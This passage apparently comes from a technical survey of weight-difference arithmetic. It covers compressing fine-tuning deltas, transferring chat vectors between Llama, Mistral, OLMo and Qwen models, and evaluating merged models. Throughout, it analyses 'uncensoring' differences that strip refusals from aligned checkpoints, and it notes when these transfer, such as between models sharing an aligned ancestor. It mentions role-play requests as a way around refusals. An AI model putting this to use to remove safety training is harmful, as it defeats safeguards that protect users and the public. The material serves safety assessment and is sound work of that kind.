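High rank does not mean that every entry matters. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced a method called DARE (drop and rescale), which sets a random share $p$ of the entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate:

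$$\hat\delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta_i}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.9$, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise, so its average is still 0.002. Each individual entry is now badly wrong, but each output of a layer sums thousands of entries multiplied by their inputs, so the random errors mostly cancel.

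In their experiments, dropping 90% of the entries in the weight difference did little harm to models fine-tuned for maths, code or following instructions. Larger models still worked with more entries dropped. A 70-billion-weight maths model worked with 99% gone, while its 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed. The remaining entries had to be rescaled. With 90% dropped and the rest rescaled, the internal activations of a 7-billion-weight maths model had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals, but without rescaling the similarity fell to about 0.68.

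*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary, because the changes need to be random only after each is scaled by the model's sensitivity to the weight being changed.

The method works poorly when the entries are large. The variance of each error is $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta_i^2$, so it grows with both the share dropped and the square of the entry. Yu and colleagues showed this with a coding model made from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. The entries were usually below 0.0002 when they subtracted Code Llama's weights, but often above 0.01 when they subtracted Llama 2's. In the second case, dropping 10% of the entries lowered the model's score on the HumanEval coding test from 63.4% to zero. The difference for the same checkpoint can therefore be very compressible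 or nearly incompressible, depending on which model's weights are subtracted.

Dropping entries shrinks a weight file only if the file format skips zeros, because an ordinary format gives a zero as much space as any other number. People often use DARE for other purposes, chiefly to reduce interference before a merge. RESTA, a repair method described later, also uses it.

### Storing one bit per entry

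BitDelta takes the opposite approach and keeps every entry, but only its sign. For each matrix it stores a plus or minus for every position and one shared number, $\alpha$, which starts as the average absolute size of the entries:

$$\hat\Delta = \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|$$

A brief calibration on general web text then adjusts $\alpha$. The difference shrank from 13.48 GB to 1.24 GB for Llama 2 7B and from 137.95 GB to 8.95 GB for Llama 2 70B. The reduction is less than sixteenfold because Liu, Xiao and colleagues left some layers uncompressed. The 7B chat model kept most of what it had learned, scoring 20.2% on GSM8K and 6.47 on MT-Bench. A rank-128 approximation scored much lower, although it takes the same amount of memory for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. If the entries follow a bell curve, the signs alone retain $2/\pi$, or about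 64%, of the squared size, spread over all directions instead of only a few.

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) combines both ideas in a method called UltraDelta, which rounds the entries to four bits and then drops 95% or 97% of them. The table shows averages over three Llama 2 models, one each for maths, code and chat. Delta-CoMe, another method in the comparison, applies singular value decomposition and then rounds the factors to different precisions.

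| Method | 7B: times smaller | 7B: average score | 13B: times smaller | 13B: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 45.4 | 1 | 50.9 |
| BitDelta | 16 | 41.9 | 16 | 48.4 |
| Delta-CoMe | 16 | 42.5 | 16 | 48.7 |
| DARE | 20 | 38.8 | 33 | 45.6 |
| DARE | 80 | 27.4 | 133 | 32.2 |
| UltraDelta | 80 | 45.6 | 133 | 52.1 |

UltraDelta's small lead over the uncompressed models is weak evidence of a real improvement, because each average covers only three tests. The 80-fold figure is the product of a fourfold saving from rounding and a twentyfold saving from dropping entries. It excludes the space needed to record which entries were kept, so a file that listed their positions would be larger.

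Heavier training makes weight differences harder to compress. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million maths examples. The average size of an entry in the weight difference rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the average singular value grew sevenfold. They then compressed the differences of five heavily trained models, including recent Qwen3 models, to one eighth of their original size. Averaged over twelve tests, plain singular value decomposition lost 36% of the gain from fine-tuning, Delta-CoMe lost 14%, and their own method lost 6%. Their method stores the sign of each entry, then adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error.

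BitDelta lost 56% in the same comparison, at one sixteenth of the size. Its scores are identical to those of an uncalibrated one-bit step elsewhere in the paper, so Li and colleagues apparently left out the calibration, and the 56% may overstate the loss.

The losses also varied widely between tests. With plain singular value decomposition, two Qwen3 models lost over 70% of their gain on a coding test but only about 15% on a test of following instructions. An average can therefore hide how much was lost on the one behaviour an assessor cares about.

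### Whether the loss of refusal survives compression

These compression studies do not include refusal in their main results. Li and colleagues' "alignment" category tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* scored its chat models on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Liu, Xiao and colleagues warn in an appendix that compression may lose alignment information and ask for better ways to detect it.

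In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned aligned models on small sets of harmful examples, reduced the resulting weight differences to one bit per entry with BitDelta, and added them back to the aligned models. These are in effect uncensoring differences, though the paper doesn't call them that. A language model then judged the answers to 100 harmful requests.

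| Model | Harmful-answer rate, aligned | After harmful fine-tuning | With the difference at one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2 7B | 27% | 24% | 25% |

Compression undid most of the damage in the Llama models and about two fifths of it in Mistral. Qwen2 showed no damage on this test. Rounding the whole fine-tuned model to lower precision, instead of only the difference, left the rates almost unchanged. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by roughly 1% to 13% in relative terms.

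The exact rates may be unreliable. The study counts an answer as harmful if it scores above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. If 26% of the answers score above 3, the average cannot exceed 3.52, but the paper gives 3.69 for the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rates, at least for the two Llama models, whose average scores also fell sharply.

This kind of loss can help or harm safety, depending on the checkpoint the difference is added to. Liu, Sun and colleagues added their differences to aligned models, so a damaged difference left more of the original refusal in place. A chat vector is added to a pre-trained model and contains the safety training itself, so the same damage could make the result less safe, a concern raised in the BitDelta appendix.

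The result does not carry over to extracted adapters either. One-bit rounding gives every entry in a matrix the same size, removing the differences in size between them, whereas extraction keeps the strongest directions. If the loss of refusal lies mainly in those directions, an extracted adapter might preserve it well. None of these studies compared the two, so a harmful-answer rate measured on one version of a difference is weak evidence about another, and an assessor should test the version that people will load.

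### What a small file changes

Small files make variants of a model cheap to keep. If each compressed difference is a fraction $\rho$ of the size of a model of size $\mathcal{M}$, then one base model and $K$ differences take

$$(1+\rho K)\,\mathcal{M}$$

instead of $K\mathcal{M}$. Sixteen variants of an 8-billion-weight model at one eighth of the size need 48 GB, compared with 256 GB for sixteen full checkpoints. Adapters cost less still. As *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes for image generators, people can store and share LoRA weights separately from the base model. Someone who already has an aligned checkpoint may therefore need to download only a few megabytes to stop it refusing.

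Vasani and colleagues report that an extracted adapter also loads more than ten times faster than a full checkpoint. A server can keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each request. Li and colleagues fitted sixteen compressed variants of Llama 3.1 8B into 63 GB on a single 80 GB graphics card, which could not hold eight uncompressed ones. On such a server, one user could be talking to the aligned model and the next to an uncensored version. Inspecting the base checkpoint would not reveal this, so an assessor also has to ask which adapters the server loads and for whom.

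A person running only one model loses most of these savings. Liu, Sun and colleagues point out that the computer still has to load the full base model and add the difference to it, so memory use is no lower than for an ordinary checkpoint. The user can shrink the base separately, but this lowers quality somewhat. With the Llama 2 7B base at 8 bits per weight, the BitDelta chat model scored 6.16 on MT-Bench instead of 6.47, and at 2 bits it scored 4.96.

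The base model also supplies nearly all of the ability. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a fine-tuning difference with little effect, but dropping 10% of the weights of a complete 13-billion-weight chat model cut its instruction-following score from 67.2 to 8.6. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the pre-trained model already has. An uncensoring adapter of a few megabytes has little room for new knowledge, so the danger of the resulting answers depends mainly on the knowledge already in the base model.

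## Which other models a difference will work on

People sometimes add a difference to a model other than the one it came from, such as the next release or a version that another company has fine-tuned. An assessor can judge how likely this is to work by checking, in order, the shapes of the weight matrices, the vocabulary, the ancestry of the two models, and how much training separates them. Mismatched shapes usually stop the addition with an error, but mismatched ancestry does not, so the result loads like any other checkpoint even if the difference has had no useful effect or has damaged the model.

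### Shapes and vocabulary

Adding weights position by position requires a target model with the same layers and matrix sizes. A checkpoint's configuration file lists these, so the check takes minutes. A difference from Llama 2 7B does not fit Llama 2 13B, and it may not fit a newer release of similar size either. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade to a base model with fewer layers than the old one. Three quarters of the new model's layers use a different kind of attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another. Their matrices differ from the old ones, so much of the old adapter cannot be applied.

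A weight difference may not work on another model even if their layers match in number and size. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers with identical matrix sizes, so a difference from one can be added to every layer of the other. But Meta and Mistral AI trained their models separately, so the difference should have no useful effect.

A model's vocabulary is its numbered list of tokens. The length of that list sets the size of two matrices: the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into numbers, and the output matrix, which scores each possible next token. Developers who adapt a model to another language often add tokens for it, so these two matrices no longer match the original's in size, although the rest of the network still does. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) had this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model made from Mistral 7B. They added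 the weight difference to all the weights except those two matrices.

Two vocabularies can also have the same length but number their tokens differently. Adding the difference then produces no error, but it applies one token's change to another. An assessor should therefore compare the token lists as well as their lengths.

### A common ancestor: the chat vector study

Separate training runs arrange their neurons differently, so the next check is whether both models were trained from the same pre-trained checkpoint. Model cards usually name the parent model. When two models share a parent, the chat vector study is good evidence that a safety-related difference can work on one that has had a lot of further training.

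Huang and colleagues wanted to build chat models in languages other than English without repeating the costly alignment stage. They further pre-trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then fine-tuned it on about 80,000 question-and-answer pairs generated by GPT-4. They then added the chat vector of the original Llama 2, which comes from Meta's mainly English chat training. They also tried adding the vector without the fine-tuning step. For comparison, they gave Meta's chat model the same Chinese training.

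GPT-3.5 judged each model's answers to 200 Chinese test requests of each of seven types. The table gives the harmful-answer rates.

| Type of request | Fine-tuned, no chat vector | Fine-tuned, chat vector added | Chat vector added, no fine-tuning | Chat model given the Chinese training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Discrimination | 24.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
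| Crime | 37.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Privacy and property | 15.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| Ethics | 4.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Mental health | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The vector greatly reduced harmful answers wherever the fine-tuned model had been unsafe. The model already gave very few harmful answers on physical harm and mental health, and the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% on physical harm represents one more harmful answer. Averaged over the seven types, the harmful-answer rate fell from 21.4% to 3.4%.

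In the last column, the safety training came first. The Chinese training then undid part of it, and the model answered 14.5% of the crime requests unsafely. Adding the vector after the Chinese training worked better. This matters for uncensoring too, because a difference can take effect on a model after its developer has finished training it.

The transferred safety held up less well when requests asked the model to play a role, a common way of getting around refusals. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 46.6% of these requests without the vector and 32.1% with it. The model made from Meta's chat model did about as well, at 31.3%. Adding the vector without fine-tuning gave the lowest rate, 23.0%.

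Another test counted toxic continuations of about 2,200 opening phrases. Adding the vector to the model with only further pre-training cut the share from 8% to 1% in Chinese and from 15% to 2% in English. (The study labels these figures as percentages but prints them as 0.08 and so on. With so few phrases, 0.01% would be less than one text, so they must be fractions.)

The vector also gave the models the ability to chat. GPT-4 rated their answers to 80 general questions on a scale up to ten. The model with only further pre-training and the vector scored 7.03, and the fine-tuned model without the vector scored 6.13. In a 7-billion-weight version, Chinese fine-tuning cut the English score to 1.64. The model with the vector scored 7.04 in English and slightly higher than the fine-tuned one in Chinese.

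Huang and colleagues also report that adding the vector did not erase knowledge, but their evidence for this is weak. The 7-billion-weight model scored 25.9% on a four-option Traditional Chinese knowledge test before the addition and 26.9% after, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Automatic judges gave all the safety and helpfulness scores, and no humans checked them.

### The effect of strength

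The results for a second Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, depend heavily on the scaling coefficient. Huang and colleagues added the chat vector at full and half strength to two versions of the model, one with only further pre-training and one that was fine-tuned. The language column gives the share of replies in Chinese to the safety requests, and the helpfulness scores are out of ten.

| Version of Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Harmful-answer rate, insults | Harmful-answer rate, crime | Replies in Chinese | Helpfulness |
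|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, full strength | 2.5% | 0.5% | 20.9% | 7.07 |
| Not fine-tuned, half strength | 47.5% | 17.0% | 99.9% | 4.61 |
| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 5.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 7.58 |
| Fine-tuned, full strength | 2.0% | 1.0% | 48.1% | 7.86 |
| Fine-tuned, half strength | 1.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 7.89 |

Without fine-tuning, adding the vector at full strength made the model refuse but also made it answer mostly in English. At half strength, the model answered in Chinese again but lost much of its safety and helpfulness. This is probably because the vector contains Meta's whole chat training, which taught refusing, answering helpfully and answering in English together. A single number scales all three, so no setting could keep the refusals and completely remove the English.

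The fine-tuned version did not have this trade-off. It could already answer and refuse in Chinese, so it needed less from the vector, and half strength gave good results on every measure. The right strength therefore depends on the target model as well as the difference. A publisher's test at one strength on one model is weak evidence of how the same file will work at another strength or on another model.

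Two gaps in the data limit what the half-strength result shows. The study doesn't report harmful-answer rates for this model with neither fine-tuning nor a vector, so it is unclear how much half strength improved on that baseline. The judge was also instructed to assess only whether a reply was safe and appropriate, so an English refusal to a Chinese question could count as safe. Many of the replies judged safe at full strength may have been refusals in the wrong language.

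### Other chat vectors, Mistral and Korean

Huang and colleagues then took chat vectors from two other public chat models built on Llama 2, Xwin and Tülu 2, and added each to the Traditional Chinese model. The helpfulness scores were 7.28 and 6.85, close to the 7.03 from Meta's own chat vector.

Adding the chat vector of Mistral's instruction-tuned model to Breeze at half strength, without the two vocabulary matrices, produced a model that scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the chat version trained by Breeze's developer. A Korean model made from Llama 2 7B scored 6.08 with the Llama 2 chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary Korean fine-tuning, and it replied in Korean to every general question.

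These extra tests measured only helpfulness, so the evidence on safety comes entirely from the Chinese models based on Llama. Every target in the study also shared a pre-trained ancestor with its vector, so the results support transfer across languages within a family, but the study didn't test transfer between Llama and Mistral. RESTA, a repair method covered later, also adds a safety difference to models fine-tuned for different tasks and languages.

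### From one release to the next

A new release tests a difference in another way, because the developer has changed the pre-trained model itself. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved differences between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, mostly to find out whether developers could avoid repeating alignment for every release. Write $m_s$ and $m_s'$ for the source model before and after fine-tuning, and $m_t$ and $m_t'$ for the target. Their hypothesis is that similar training changes both models in nearly the same way:

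$$m_s' - m_s \approx m_t' - m_t$$

If so, adding the source's difference to $m_t$ should give a model close to $m_t'$ without any training. They tested this in both directions on the 8-billion-weight models. The table shows percentage scores on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths, general knowledge and following precise instructions.

| Model | School maths | Competition maths | General knowledge | Following instructions |
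|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, aligned | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, aligned | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0, pre-trained | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0, pre-trained, with the 3.1 chat vector | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, pre-trained | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1, pre-trained, with the 3.0 chat vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

The ability to follow instructions transferred almost completely. On competition maths, each model given another release's vector scored much closer to the aligned model the vector came from than to its own release's aligned model. Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 vector reached 29.9%, near the 28.8% of aligned Llama 3.0 and far below the 50.3% of aligned Llama 3.1. The vector thus carried over the strengths and weaknesses of its original training. Transfer was weaker on graduate-level science questions, where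 the 3.1 vector raised Llama 3.0 only from 22.3% to 25.9%, although both aligned models scored above 31%.

This was also a fairly easy test. The two pre-trained models differ by at most two points on every measure in the table, which suggests they are very similar.

Weight differences that include later alignment stages also transferred. Lin and colleagues took Tülu 3.1, a chat model that another developer built on Llama 3.1 with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They subtracted the weights of pre-trained Llama 3.1 and added the difference to pre-trained Llama 3.0, whose score rose from 55.6% to 85.8% on school maths and from 34.5% to 82.6% on instruction following.

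Another of their experiments is closer in form to moving an uncensoring difference to a new release, because the source and target were both aligned checkpoints. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3.0 on Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish, subtracted the aligned Llama 3.0, and added each difference to the aligned Llama 3.1. Accuracy on a translated knowledge test rose from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. The aligned Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, which scored 29.0%, so adding the difference did not help.

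### How far apart two checkpoints can be

A difference can fail badly even between models with a common ancestor and identical shapes if too much has changed between them. Lin and colleagues showed this with five checkpoints that the developer of OLMo 2 7B published from the middle of pre-training. The first three come from the main stage, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and the last two from a short second stage on higher-quality and more technical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added every resulting difference to every other checkpoint. The table gives accuracy on school maths.

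| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference added | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Difference from 1 | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Difference from 2 | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Difference from 3 | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Difference from 4 | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
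| Difference from 5 | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Transfer between the last two checkpoints worked about as well as fine-tuning. Checkpoint 5 scored slightly higher with the difference from checkpoint 4 than with its own fine-tuning. The differences from checkpoints 1 and 2 cut checkpoint 5's accuracy from 65.5% to below 20%, although they came from training meant to improve maths.

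The number of training steps is a poor measure of how far apart two checkpoints are. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, yet each one's difference improved the other, raising checkpoint 3 from 24.4% to 39.8% and checkpoint 2 from 19.4% to 25.0%. Checkpoint 4 is only 6,000 steps after checkpoint 3, but its difference did not improve checkpoint 3. The change in training data between them probably matters more than the number of steps, which fits the earlier finding in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* that the subject of extra pre-training matters more than its length.

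Lin and colleagues propose that transfer works best between linearly connected models. This is plausible, but they infer it from the transfer scores and do not report the loss along the line between the checkpoints. They also suggest that stronger models make better use of transferred fine-tuning. The two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment because the two strong checkpoints are also the two closest to each other.

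Some abilities transferred further than others. When Lin and colleagues added the complete alignment of the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3, the school maths score rose only to 40.2%, compared with 85.3% for the aligned model. Instruction following rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, compared with 75.6% for the aligned model. A way of responding seems to transfer further than a skill that depends on what the model already knows. Refusal is also a way of responding, so it might transfer similarly, but the study did not test safety.

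The same alignment barely changed even instruction following on a very early checkpoint, and it cut the checkpoint's general knowledge score from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 1.4%. That is far below guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored.

When adding a difference fails because the models are mismatched, further fine-tuning can overcome the mismatch. Checkpoint 5 with the difference from checkpoint 1 added rose from 19.6% to 78.6% after further fine-tuning, above the 75.5% from fine-tuning alone.

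### Predicting transfer from direction

Ideally, an assessor could predict whether a difference will transfer by comparing two files. *Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) offers a candidate measure. Its method, ADAPT, produces smaller versions of chat and reasoning models. The researchers removed about half of a pre-trained model's layers and trained the remaining layers, called the student, to imitate the full model. They did this only once, then subtracted the untrained student's weights from the trained student's and added the difference to students cut from other versions of the same model.

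The transferred difference often worked about as well as training each student separately, particularly on maths. To find out when it would work this well, Zhou and colleagues also trained the other students and compared each one's own weight difference with the transferred one.

| Models | Cosine similarity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | Reliable |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct and Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.73 | Reliable |
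| Olmo 3 7B Think (a reasoning model) | 0.64 | Partly reliable |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking (a reasoning model) | 0.57 | Partly reliable |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.30 | Unreliable |

Transfer became less reliable as the similarity fell. The two differences were always within about 8% of each other in size, so direction is a more likely explanation than size.

This is only a correlation across seven models, and Zhou and colleagues call it preliminary. They also describe Llama's transfer inconsistently, as unreliable when they discuss these similarities but as comparable to separate training in the caption to the Llama results. Some of the losses in the reasoning models came from formatting errors. The transferred difference came from training without the markers that separate a model's reasoning from its answer, so the students sometimes wrote malformed markers, and one test couldn't extract their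 answers.

The measure is also hard to use in practice because it requires the target's own difference, which exists only after someone has done the training that transfer was supposed to avoid. To compute the measure for an uncensoring difference, an assessor would need an uncensored version of the target, and could then simply test that version. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one. The ADAPT difference also contained a change from imitation training and had nothing to do with safety.

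### Trained adapters face the same limits

A trained adapter is a compact weight difference, so it needs the same matrix shapes and benefits from the same shared ancestry. Wang and Antognini (2024) say in *Trans-LoRA* that an adapter's weights are specific to its base model and that developers have to retrain their adapters when they replace that model. Adapters have a small advantage over full differences because many leave the embedding and output matrices unchanged, so a longer vocabulary doesn't necessarily stop them from loading.

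Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, tested how LoRA adapters perform on a newer release of their base model without retraining. They trained separate adapters for maths and code on Qwen2 7B and InternLM2 7B, then moved them to the next releases, Qwen2.5 and InternLM2.5, which have the same architecture.

| Upgrade and test | Old model, old adapter | New model, old adapter | New model, new adapter |
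|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school maths | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5, HumanEval coding | 62.8% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 to 2.5, school maths | 74.4% | 39.5% | 79.6% |
| InternLM2 to 2.5, HumanEval coding | 47.6% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

Maths accuracy fell by about half, while coding improved. The coding gains may come mostly from the newer models being better at code, since the comparison does not include results for the new model without an adapter. On yes-or-no questions, the Qwen adapter's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 18.1%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

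Gu and colleagues trace the losses to the feed-forward parts of each layer, which are thought to store much of a model's knowledge. These parts behaved differently in the new releases, while the attention parts behaved much as before. The team kept Qwen's maths accuracy at 84.6% after the upgrade by changing how it trained the adapters. A maker can therefore design an adapter to keep working after an update, so a poor result for one adapter does not show that every adapter for the old release will fail.

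Smaller updates to a model do less harm to adapters made for the earlier version. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, shop reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn. After each stage, they tested an adapter made for the original model. It always did worse than on the original model but better than no adapter. It did best after the news stage, even though the model had by then had the most further training, perhaps because news resembles the original training data. This is further evidence that the amount of training alone does not determine whether a weight difference still works.

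None of these studies compared the two forms directly by training an adapter and a full difference on the same data and moving both to another base model, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The nearest is a small check in *Donors and Recipients* (2025) on a different kind of transfer, in which training on one task or language affects performance on others. The effects of adapters and full fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.83 and were almost equal on average, but they moved a given score in the same direction only about 67% of the time. Comparing Lin and colleagues' results with Gu and colleagues' would not fill the gap, because the models, training and update sizes all differed.

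*Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports transfer even between model families, as do Wang and Antognini, but these methods convert or retrain the adapter instead of adding it unchanged.

### Differences that remove refusals

All of these experiments moved changes that make a model more useful or safer. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) also transfers safety, by taking a safety direction from one model's internal activations and using it to edit another model's weights. This made both a 14-billion-weight model and its 32-billion-weight relative safer without a substantial loss of ability. The claim that safety-removing differences transfer equally well is partly inferred from such results.

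There are good reasons to take seriously the inference from helpful differences to harmful ones. Both are applied with the same arithmetic, and the weights of models with a shared ancestor line up in either case. Removing refusals may also be easier than adding them, since even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. A difference that only roughly matches the target model might therefore still remove them.

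But the two tasks differ in one important way. The Chinese models had lost or never had most of their safety training, and the chat vector supplied it. An uncensoring difference has to cancel safety training that the target already has. As a simplification, suppose that refusal is a separate part of the weights, $r_s$ in the source model and $r_t$ in the target. A perfect uncensoring difference for the source is then $-r_s$, and adding it to the target leaves

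$$r_t - r_s$$

If the target is a fine-tuned version of the same aligned checkpoint, it has inherited $r_s$, so $r_t$ should be nearly equal to $r_s$ and little refusal would remain. If a developer aligned the target separately from the same pre-trained checkpoint, $r_t$ could be quite different and more refusal might survive. The work on safety subspaces showed that real weights do not separate this neatly, but the distinction should still hold roughly.

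Sharing an aligned ancestor is therefore a stronger reason for concern than sharing only a pre-trained one. If the target model descends from the same aligned checkpoint that someone uncensored, an assessor should expect the weight difference to work on it unless a test shows otherwise. If the target is a new release with its own alignment, the Llama results make transfer plausible, but the OLMo results show that a mismatched difference can also ruin the model, so that it rarely refuses but can barely answer anything.

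## Testing the model that the arithmetic produces

A model damaged by the arithmetic may also stop refusing, so a low refusal rate alone does not show that uncensoring worked. An assessor needs three measurements: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often the answers it does give are harmful, and how well it handles ordinary tasks.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* where the first two differ. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google. They trained one to refuse, using 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset of requests that try to trick a model into complying. They trained the other to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and then merged the two versions.

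| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused | Harm level graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Trained to grade harm | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Plain average of the two | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |

The version trained to grade harm refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, but this alone doesn't establish that it is uncensored. It was trained to reply with a grade, so it probably graded most of the requests instead of carrying them out. Confirming this would require checking the replies.

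The last column has a similar problem. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the original model's 0.3% suggests that it was not replying in the required format. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that merging largely destroys the model's ability to recognize harm, but the merged model's 12.7% is also below chance and may only mean that the model had mostly stopped giving grades.

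The third measurement shows whether the arithmetic has broken the model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) added a chat vector with coefficients above 1. When the coefficient rose from 1.1 to 2, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 75.4% to 10.3%, and the score on hard competition maths fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. A model this damaged might give few harmful answers only because it gives few coherent ones. Song and Zheng also warn that subtracting a vector aggressively often reduces fluency and task performance.

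### Keyword checks and model judges

The easiest way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This misses refusals that are worded differently or written in another language. It also counts a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then answers in full. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the search counts a broken model as compliant.

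A second language model can read the whole reply and judge whether it is harmful, which avoids most of these mistakes but introduces others. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, used two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, and counted a reply as harmful only if both did. They then labelled 100 replies by hand and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

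$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Requiring both judges to agree matched the human labels on 84% of replies, a kappa of 0.66. This was a little worse than using the HarmBench classifier alone, which had a kappa of 0.78, but better than using Llama Guard alone, which had a kappa of 0.42.

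Llama Guard also gave harmful-answer rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher than the combined rule did. Changing the judge alone could make the same replies look much safer or much more dangerous, so a harmful-answer rate means little unless the publisher names the judge.

Even good judges can fail on one type of request. In the same study, adding a maths difference to two aligned models seemed to make them safer. The researchers inspected the replies and found that most of the apparent improvement came from how the judges had scored answers to requests for copyrighted text.

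The number of requests matters too. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ requests harmfully, the margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\, 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 points with 400 requests and 11 points with 50. With only 50 requests, a rise from 20% to 28% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Giving both models the same requests helps because some requests are harder to refuse than others.

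### Why a matched control is needed

Comparing a model before and after adding a weight difference shows that the model changed, but not which property of the difference caused the change. To identify that property, an assessor needs a control, made by adding another, harmless weight difference to the same target model in the same way.

Ma and colleagues built 120 merges following this plan. They added either a maths weight difference or one from a public uncensored checkpoint to three aligned models, using four merging methods at five strengths. They tested each merge on 400 harmful requests.

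| Target model | Harmful-answer rate, unmodified | With the maths difference | With the uncensored difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

On Qwen and Llama, the maths difference, which served as the control, never raised the rate above the starting point, so the large rise came from the content of the uncensored difference and not from merging itself. On Mistral, the two differences had nearly the same effect, so anyone who tested only the uncensored one would have credited it with a rise that maths training also produced. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's refusals, which were weak to begin with, so that almost any change weakens them further. The choice of merging method had little effect.

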